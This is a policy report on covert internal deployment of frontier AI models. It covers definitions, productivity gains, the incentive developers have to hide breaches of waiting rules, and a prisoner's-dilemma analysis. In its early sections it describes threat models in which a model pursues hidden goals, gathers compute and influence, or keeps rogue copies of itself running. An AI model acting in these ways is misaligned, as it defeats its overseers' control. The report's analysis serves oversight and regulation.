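# Covert internal deployment of AI models: incentives, detection and enforcement

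## Internal deployment, and what makes it covert

Companies that develop artificial intelligence usually have their own staff use a new model before they offer it to anyone else. Writers on AI policy call this internal deployment, and lawmakers call it internal use. Much of it is lawful. It becomes covert when a developer has a duty to an outside body, typically a regulator, to get permission, wait or report, and then breaks that duty and hides the breach. Covert deployment matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them. Outsiders know least about the newest frontier models, and developers can use these models to help build the next ones.

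### What a developer has when training ends

An AI model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. Running the model with its weights fixed is called inference. The model receives a question or task and produces text or computer code. Engineers also save copies of the weights at intervals during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a model that can be run even while training continues.

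A developer can start using a new model internally the day it is finished, because the weights are a file on computers it owns or rents, the chips that run inference are already there, and the staff already have tools built around an earlier model. A public release takes longer because the company must first set prices, find capacity for a great many customers and add filters against misuse, which it doesn't have to do before giving a few hundred employees access.

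Anthropic described how one internal deployment began in its system card (the document a company publishes on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding security flaws in software. Signs during training worried the company, so it held back an early version for a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had never done before. The review went well, and Anthropic allowed internal use of the early version on 24 February 2026.

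### How long models stay inside

Internal deployment is usually defined as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". The definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Their best-known example is GPT-4, which they say OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023.

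OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further adjustment before launching the model. In its launch announcement, it added that staff had also been using GPT-4 for support, sales, content moderation and programming, with "great impact", but it did not say when they began. GPT-4 was therefore available inside the company for about half a year before launch, and staff used it for ordinary work as well as safety work for some part of that time.

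The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are firmer. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the internal period at six weeks or more before the public announcement, which matches the 42 days between 24 February and 7 April 2026. However, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a forum post, presents evidence that some outside partners had the model well before 7 April. If so, the period when only Anthropic had the model was shorter than the period before the public announcement.

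Some models are only ever used inside the company that developed them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats internal deployment as an umbrella term for arrangements that may be temporary or permanent, and that differ in who has access and how much the model does unsupervised. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a lasting arrangement in which Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model for coding, for longer tasks carried out by AI agents and for generating data, and the company had no plans to release it.

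Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the word "exclusively" leaves out too much. A model on sale to the public may also be writing the code that trains its successor, and the developer's controls over that work matter just as much as they would if the model were unreleased. They would instead count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged" work, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure. They call models that outsiders cannot get "unreleased models". This seems right as a point about risk, but the narrower sense is still more useful for studying concealment, because outsiders can at least examine a model that is on sale. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense, though the list of privileged tasks will help with some difficult cases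 below.

### Why anyone would regulate it

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers, which they present as scenarios. The first is loss of control. A developer might unknowingly hand AI research to a model that pursues and hides goals nobody intended, and the model could gather computing resources and influence over its successors while appearing to do its job. When they wrote, in April 2025, the evidence that models could pursue hidden goals came from controlled tests, and the models were not good at it. The second danger is a hidden concentration of power. If models speed up research mainly by improving software, a company could pull far ahead without the large hardware purchases that outsiders would notice, and whoever controls the model inside the company would face few checks.

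*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in January 2025, makes a more general case for acting early. Safety tests before sale, such as crash tests for cars, make sense where the main risk falls on the buyer, but METR argues that a powerful AI model can harm people who never buy it. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue unintended goals while it works inside the company. All of these can happen before a test on the eve of release, so METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum. If METR is right, rules should take effect before launch day.

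### The two elements of covert use

Covert internal deployment requires a breached duty and concealment, and neither will do alone.

The duty must be owed to someone outside the company. It may be a duty to obtain approval, to wait for a fixed period or to report what the model is doing. A developer that breaks its own published policy may cause a scandal, but it breaches such a duty only if a law or an agreement makes the policy binding.

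Concealment means hiding the use from the body that is owed the duty. A developer that reports its internal use to a regulator in confidence has concealed nothing from the regulator, even if the public never learns of it. A developer that misreads a rule in good faith and files an incomplete report has breached the duty, but it has not concealed anything unless it discovers the error and keeps quiet.

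Later sections return to the following hypothetical case. A developer finishes training a frontier model. A rule allows safety testing but bars the developer from using the model for AI research for 60 days, and requires it to tell a regulator about any earlier use. On day 3, with their managers' approval, staff use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, and nobody tells the regulator.

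The breach happens on day 3, and if the work continues, the developer gets up to 57 days of research that the rule was meant to prevent. The breach is covert because the developer doesn't tell the regulator about it. If the developer had told the regulator on day 4 that it did not intend to wait, it would have been openly defying the rule. That would also be serious, but the regulator would know about the breach and could decide how to respond.

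### What it is not

Lawful internal use that a company merely keeps to itself is close to covert deployment but falls outside the definition. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes months of internal use before release as normal for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and describes the testing done in that time as welcome. In late 2022, the public did not know what OpenAI's staff were doing with GPT-4, but this secrecy could not have breached the main frontier-AI rules in Europe and the United States, which date from 2025 (surveyed in Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). Anthropic's "Model 2" falls outside the definition for another reason, since the company openly described the use in its own risk report. A later section covers which of today's internal uses carry a legal duty.

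Employees sometimes use AI tools that their employer has not approved, for instance by pasting company documents into an outside chatbot. In these cases, the employer is the one who doesn't know. The distinction can be less clear in a variation of the 60-day case where a single engineer starts the model on day 3 against instructions. The developer may still be responsible for the breach, depending on how the rule assigns responsibility, but it has not hidden anything until a manager finds out and decides not to report it.

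Theft of weights is a separate problem, because the thief runs the model and the developer is the victim. AI Frontiers points out that a rival state would have to steal models before their release to reach the front of the field rather than follow close behind. This gives all developers a reason to guard their internal models well, including those that obey every rule.

The last related concept, "persistent rogue internal deployment", has a confusingly similar name. It refers to a model that keeps itself running inside the company without authorisation, and Anthropic's separate risk report on Mythos Preview lists it among the ways a model could cause harm. Stix and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model makes hidden copies of itself. The developer then does not know what is running on its own machines, whereas in covert internal deployment it does. An auditor might find it hard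 to tell the two apart at first, since either could leave computing work with no explanation in the records.

### Hard cases

Read literally, the definition from Stix and colleagues covers any access or usage inside the company, even a run made only to test the model. A 60-day rule that leaves room for safety testing needs a narrower definition, under which a model counts as deployed once it is available for real work. The main difficulty is defining real work. A workable test is whether people rely on the model's output for some purpose beyond learning about the model. If they look at the output only to learn about the model, they are testing it.

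Safety testing mostly passes this test. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release, and began testing earlier checkpoints before training was over. All of that required running the model, so a rule against running it at all would prevent the checks that a waiting period is supposed to allow time for. But a model can also be the tester. Charnock and colleagues reasonably include evaluations and safety research among their privileged tasks, because staff who use a new model to grade a different model are relying on its judgment. In the 60-day case, attacking the new model on day 3 would be testing it, while having it inspect the successor's safety would be using it for work, even with a good motive.

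Generating training data is a harder case. OpenAI used GPT-4 to help train GPT-4. In one method, a copy of the model used a rubric written by people to classify a reply, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as an evasive one. The classification then became part of the reward for further training. In another, GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the false statements in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked again, up to five times. OpenAI added the resulting pairs of answers to the training data for a second model, which scored GPT-4's replies.

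Somebody certainly relied on GPT-4's output in this case, but the output went back into making GPT-4, and it would be odd to say that a developer deploys a model by training it. It is more sensible to count a model as deployed when its data goes to a different model. In the 60-day case, a checkpoint that helps to finish its own training would still be in training, while one that writes training data for its successor would count as deployed. This line is not perfectly sharp, because a successor may begin as a copy of the old weights that is then trained further. A rule that counts 60 days from the end of training has to define when training ends and whether checkpoints count. This matters in practice, because Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview.

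A third difficulty arises after approval. Kwon and Casper observe that one assessed model can branch into many variants through fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training that adapts a model to some purpose. They imagine a system that passes an assessment in January, then is fine-tuned daily and gains new tools throughout February. No single change looks important, but by March the system may be able to do things that nobody assessed. Stix and colleagues add that such variants can be hard to track even for the company that makes them. Whether using the March version breaches a duty depends on whether the regulator approved a particular set of weights or any version up to a certain level of capability. If the approval doesn't specify which, a developer can believe in good faith that it still holds, though that is much harder once the developer's own tests have shown a large jump in capability.

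The hardest case is internal use that grows gradually. Stix and colleagues distinguish light professional help, support for a stream of work, and a "virtual worker" that handles whole projects and makes its own decisions. A company can move from the first to the last without deciding to. Kwon and Casper observe that regulation tends to assume a moment of deployment when an assessment can take place, but there may be no such moment inside a company. The California and New York statutes refer to using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word.

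Suppose that on day 3 an engineer gives the new model a bug in the successor's training code to see whether it can find the fault. The model finds it, and the engineer keeps the repair. By day 20 the whole team sends the model every bug. By the test above, the model was already at work on day 3, because the repair stayed in the code. That test is strict, and a legislator might reasonably prefer a threshold that exempts small experiments, such as a number of users or hours of computing. A threshold would settle when the breach occurred. It would matter less to whether the developer concealed the breach, since a developer unsure whether it has crossed the threshold can always ask the regulator.

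## What a developer gains by using a new model before anyone else

In the 60-day case, the developer breaks the rule on day 3 and gets up to 57 days of research with its new model. If it had obeyed, its staff would have kept working with the previous model, so it gains only what the new model adds to the old one. That gain is smaller than most published figures on AI and productivity suggest, since those usually compare AI help with no AI help. The developer may still find the breach worthwhile, partly because it can run so many copies of a new model at once.

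### Why copies are cheap

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A dense model uses every weight to process each token. The chip multiplies a number by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. Training adds a second pass, which runs backwards through the model to work out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the first. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a model trained on D tokens. Jared Kaplan and colleagues set out both approximations in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

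Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so the computing power used to train a model is enough to run it on about three times as much text as it was trained on.

Take an imaginary model with 200 billion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens over 90 days. Training takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 7.7 × 10¹⁸ a second. Processing one token takes 4 × 10¹¹, so the same cluster of chips could process about 19 million tokens a second. If each copy works at 50 tokens a second, that is enough for some 386,000 copies, each getting through more than four million tokens a day. (A "copy" here is a separate stream of work. One set of weights in a chip's memory can serve many streams.)

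Real clusters would run fewer copies. In training, the chips process huge batches of tokens together, but a model writes one token at a time because each depends on the last, so the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If inference is one-fifth as efficient as training, the cluster would run about 77,000 copies.

The 6ND formula also fits only pretraining, in which a model learns from a mass of text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes this from the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as writing code. In reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts at a task, which is itself inference, and the developer then adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. A developer that relies heavily on this stage needs more computing power than 6ND suggests, so it may be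 able to run more copies than in the example.

Sparse models use only some of their weights for each token. The three-to-one ratio still holds if N counts only the weights in use, but the chips must keep all the weights in memory, which makes inference harder to run efficiently. Long documents also require operations that 2N leaves out. These complications don't change the conclusion much, because even if 77,000 were a hundred times too high, the developer would still have 770 tireless extra workers on the day training ended.

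Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of what research by AI agents can cost. The company gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

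### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A large number of copies could also produce a lot of work that nobody needs. The best outside evidence that AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Evaluators equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), although developers give it access and free use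 of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace seen from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate was tentative, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which is the safer number for the industry as a whole. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, but it didn't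 determine which explains the difference.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a compatible account in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

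Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to describe in general terms what it had left out, but it said much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so even the full evidence might not settle the matter.

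An earlier episode shows how a developer's public account can understate its speed compared with its private one. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, but one that less than doubled the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had the private version, so this was not concealed from it, but readers of the public version would have formed a rather different impression.

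### Code and researcher productivity

METR measured how fast models improve. Anthropic has published figures on how much its staff produce, and these are more striking and harder to interpret.

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

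How much the eightfold rise in code overstates the gain in researchers' real output is disputed. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate that gain, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. Part of the argument concerns work other than coding. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week on code and half on reading, planning and meetings, and every project needs both in fixed proportion. If AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise is possible under these assumptions only if coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of the week. Otherwise, either AI has also sped up the rest of the job, or engineers now produce a lot of code that they would never have bothered to write before.

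The second explanation must be at least partly true, because Anthropic gives examples of it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody had planned to make them, so they did not bring the next model four years closer.

In March 2026, between the start of internal use and the public announcement, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Evidence from inside an internal deployment is rare, but these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower.

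Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the gain much lower. It argues that if the claim were literally true, Anthropic would gain as much from its AI as from having staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay calls this very unlikely and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 carried little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence on the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had found that people are bad at answering such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

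The poll also has a more basic problem as an estimate of what a developer gains from a breach. The staff who said "four times" were comparing Mythos Preview with no AI, but in February they had been using Opus 4.6. Someone deciding whether to wait 60 days needs to know the difference between those two models, which nobody has published.

In one test that Anthropic runs on successive models, the model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so a real training run is unlikely to speed up 52-fold.

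Anthropic also tested the models' judgment. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the answer was better than the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview as better 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had done well, the models' answers were better only about 20% of the time. On this evidence, a new model gives noticeably better advice than one released five months earlier, but is still no substitute for a good researcher who is working well.

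### How far ahead the internal models are

The internal-external gap is the difference, in capability or in time, between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. It roughly indicates how much a developer gains by using its newest model, and it determines how much of the developer's progress outsiders do not see.

METR's assessment included a chart of AECI scores for Anthropic's public and internal models. Brinton's forum post *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) used the chart to calculate the gap between the two for each day from late February to late September, and found an average of about 5 points. The average rises to 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable, a public model, and falls to 4.5 in another variant.

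The best scores on Epoch AI's public index have been rising by about 14 points a year, but that rate can't be used to convert the 5-point gap into months because the two indexes have different scales. Anthropic's version adds many of its own unpublished benchmarks, so a point on one need not equal a point on the other. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch's independent ones. A proper conversion would need the trend in AECI itself over the same months. Until someone publishes that calculation, the 5 points show that the gap was real and lasted for most of the period, but not how long an outsider would have had to wait to catch up.

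Brinton's figure may also be too small here, because the chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. A team working on the successor could have had a checkpoint sooner, and a developer breaking a rule would probably give the model to such a team first.

The gap also affects what outsiders believe about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the trend. That reading is hard to sustain with the internal models included, since adding the latest one raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Forecasters outside the company had expected much less, and Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt's prediction of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

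In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen, because when models improve faster, the same delay produces a larger difference in ability. If the pace has doubled, the six weeks that Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic represented about twelve weeks of progress at the older rate. Patel also expects the delay to grow, because preparing a model for the public, including training it in skills such as designing slides, takes staff away from building the next one. He bases this second prediction on developers' incentives, and competition for customers could still push them to release quickly.

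### How an early start adds up

AI research automation, the use of AI models to build better ones, makes a developer's head start grow over time. If a model finds a cheaper training method on day 10, the developer can use it in every later training run. The next model then arrives earlier and can speed up work on the one after it. When each generation helps build the next, people call the process recursive self-improvement.

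Suppose that building the new model's successor would take 180 days if staff used the old model, and that the new model makes them 1.2 times as fast. (The 1.2 is a guess, but a reasonable one. If AI has taken Anthropic from 1.2 times its old pace to 2 times, and three successive models contributed equally, each multiplied the pace by a little under 1.2.) A developer that obeys the 60-day rule works for 60 days at the old pace and then needs another 100 at the new one, for a total of 160 days. A developer that switches after three days finishes in 150.5 days, which saves 9.5 days. If the new model made staff 1.5 times as fast, switching early would save 19 days.

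A lead of nine and a half days is small, but it grows if the developer does the same with every generation. Suppose each new model again multiplies the pace by 1.2 and takes the same amount of work to build. After five generations, the developer is about 48 days ahead of an identical rival that waited each time. Both are then working at about 2.5 times their original pace, so they can do as much research in 48 days as they could in nearly 120 days at the start. The lead therefore grows steadily when measured in days, and faster when measured in research progress.

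A far more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives results of the same order as these. In that model, a wait of 60 to 90 days on every model delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A single breach would therefore probably gain a developer days or weeks, while systematic breach could gain it months, which may be enough at that stage to determine which company leads.

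### What limits the gain

The calculation assumes that the new model speeds up research as a whole, which critics of the compounding story doubt. Under Amdahl's law, when one part of a process gets faster, the other parts limit how much total time is saved. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck, and staff have far more ideas and new tools than the company has the capacity to pursue. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet, fully on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had described "signs of life".

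In the 60-day case, a bottleneck that comes after the forbidden period need not reduce the gain. If the last 90 of the 180 days are a training run that no model can shorten, the developer that breaks the rule still saves nine and a half days, because the forbidden period falls at the beginning, when staff are designing and testing. A bottleneck within those first weeks, such as a queue for chips for experiments, would shrink the gain.

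That queue is the more serious objection. Testing ideas about training takes chips, and each copy of the model runs on chips that could have run an experiment instead. No developer would fill a whole cluster with 77,000 copies and leave no chips to test their ideas. A developer also needs chips to serve customers and train its next model.

Few figures show how developers strike this balance. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they allocate their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. The company also gave its own figures for the week of 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research took about 12% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated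 Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

These are one company's estimates for one week. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The shares cover only research and development, so they don't show how much of the company's total computing power goes to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches a disclosure that would show this, in which capabilities research takes 66% of a developer's total computing power, but that figure was made up to illustrate the proposal.

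The 12% figure can still be used to correct the earlier arithmetic. If the developer in the example gave 12% of its cluster to running copies, it would have about 46,000 of them, or 9,000 with less efficient inference. The true number might be even lower, since "AI-driven research" may include the experiments that the AI runs as well as the AI itself.

Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public evidence so far tends to support his view. The pace at Anthropic appears to have risen a great deal without faster growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain if a shortage of chips had already cancelled out the benefit of extra AI labour. This doesn't show that the next doubling will be as easy.

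A shortage of chips also limits covert use less than it limits research in general. A developer that already uses 12% of its research computing for AI-driven work can break the 60-day rule without new hardware, by replacing the old model with the new one on the same machines. If the new model is larger, those machines will run fewer copies, but each copy will do better work.

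## Why a developer might hide internal use, and what pulls the other way

In the earlier example, breaking the 60-day rule saved a developer nine and a half days on its next model. The developer would keep this advantage only if nobody found out. A regulator that knew could order the work to stop, and rivals that knew might stop waiting too. The argument that developers are tempted to hide early use has four premises:

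1. Using a new model early is valuable.
2. The rule delays that use.
3. Rivals may already be breaking the rule.
4. Outsiders can't easily tell who is complying.

Therefore, a developer has a reason to use its model early and tell nobody. This doesn't show that any developer has done so, and there are objections to each premise.

A gain of nine and a half days may be too small to justify the risk of being caught breaking the law. The developer would also be relying on a model that nobody had finished testing to help with its research, and a faulty model could introduce flaws into its successor. But the days add up over several generations of models, and they matter a great deal to a company that expects the winner to take everything. Stix and colleagues think the first company to build AI that matches human intelligence may gain a lead that others could never close.

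A rule also causes no delay if the developer would have waited anyway. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to keep each new frontier model out of research on improving later models for 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this promise with some contempt. A 60-day rule would delay Anthropic by at most 46 more days. A duty to report, which is mainly what the California and New York laws impose on internal use, doesn't delay research at all. A developer might still want to hide an embarrassing fact from a regulator, but not to save time. The argument that developers would hide internal use to save time is therefore much stronger for waiting periods and approvals than for reports.

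In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This gives some support to the suspicion that rivals are cheating, but it is evidence only of the pressure. A developer that can't see what its rivals are doing has no more reason to assume they are breaking the rule than obeying it.

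One experiment suggests how people respond when they can see a rival take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-player race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to their choices, and neither did their general attitude to risk.

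The findings about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had found nothing. The players could also see each other's moves, so the experiment suggests that a known breach would spread, but it isn't evidence of how developers behave when they can't see what others are doing.

Kwon and Casper point out that compliance is hard to observe because internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage and independent research that a public release produces whether or not the company cooperates. Anthropic wrote in September that the world can't see what is going on inside AI developers. But a developer's own staff can see it. Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates about unreleased models. A developer would gain little from breaking the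 60-day rule unless its researchers used the model, so some staff would witness any breach worth committing.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each just finished training a model and are subject to the same 60-day rule. Each decides whether to wait or use its model early, without seeing what the other does. The numbers below, where higher is better, cover everything a developer cares about, including its position in the race and its share of any danger from moving too fast.

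| | B waits | B uses its model early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A uses its model early | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by using its model early and 3 by waiting. If B uses its model early, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by using its model early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 2 when both would have got 3 by waiting.

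With these payoffs, A would break the rule even if it trusted B completely, so its decision doesn't depend on suspecting B of cheating. Suspicion matters if a developer would prefer to wait as long as others do. Suppose breaking the rule alone were worth only 2.5, perhaps because the executives disliked breaking the law. A would then wait if it trusted B, and use its model early if it didn't. Much of the disagreement about how developers would behave is about which of these games they are playing. In the second game, reassurance could be enough to keep them both waiting.

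The payoffs also assume that both developers are worse off when both move early. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a formula for rival economies that helps show when this is true. Each side's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times the other side's, where ψ measures how much it minds the other's progress. The table fits this formula (plus a constant) if early use adds 1 to a developer's capability and ψ is 2. If ψ were below 1 and the developers ignored the shared danger, both would gain when both moved early. They would then have no reason of their own to want the rule, and any loss would fall on everyone else.

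Making compliance visible changes the game because each developer can then respond to what the other does. Suppose A and B play once for each new generation of models, and each waits until it learns that the other has broken the rule, and then never waits again. Breaking the rule gains A one point in that round, but if B notices, A gets 2 points instead of 3 in every later round.

Let p be the chance that B notices, and let δ be how much A values a point in the next round compared with a point now. A permanent loss of one point per round is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). A does at least as well by waiting if

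p × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.8, the permanent loss amounts to 4 points, so a one-in-four chance of being noticed is enough to deter A. If p is zero, nothing deters it. If δ is 0.4, the loss is only two-thirds of a point, and A breaks the rule even if B is certain to notice. A developer might value the future that little if it expected the next one or two generations of models to settle the race.

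Visibility doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two developers will still cheat if each expects the other to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In its model, cooperation can hold if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains by cooperating, but both countries could still race.

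Gan also shows that monitoring has to leave enough time to respond. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later catches up faster, and the other country has less time to react. In an illustrative example, cooperation can last until month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs for countries and are of little use for judging a 60-day rule for companies, but timing matters there too. If B learns on day 55 that A started on day 3, B can recover only five days by starting at once.

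### Why the best models may stay inside

A public release reveals that a model exists and roughly what it can do, so a developer can most easily hide early use while the model stays inside the company. Patel argued in December 2026 that leading developers will increasingly keep their best models internal because the drawbacks of release are growing and its benefits are shrinking.

Releasing a model takes staff time away from research, including time spent on secure hosting with cloud companies and on legal and press questions. Patel also expects releases to carry a political risk, because he thinks AI may be able to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish within a year or two. Each new release could then threaten another group of workers, and the company might fear a public or government reaction that it could avoid by using the same model quietly for research.

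Patel thinks the reward for releasing models shrinks because a company would earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more access to today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The firm also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and internal use of Claude.

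Even if these estimates are right, customers still matter. Two-thirds of Claude's use would still come from outside the company, and internal use can grow quickly without any fall in sales. A leaked filing showed that Anthropic had an $8 billion operating loss and rapidly growing revenue (Deutscher, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*). A company with losses that large needs money from customers, or from investors who expect customers to pay eventually. Patel's argument works best for a developer so far ahead that investors would fund it even if it had little to sell, and he presents that situation as still to come.

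Safety is another reason some employees want to keep models internal. Mills reports that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which has led to debate about keeping future ones for internal use only. Patel replies that a developer whose safeguards are too weak for the public should be even less willing to let the model build its successor. He seems right about the danger, but a developer could agree and still find internal use more profitable.

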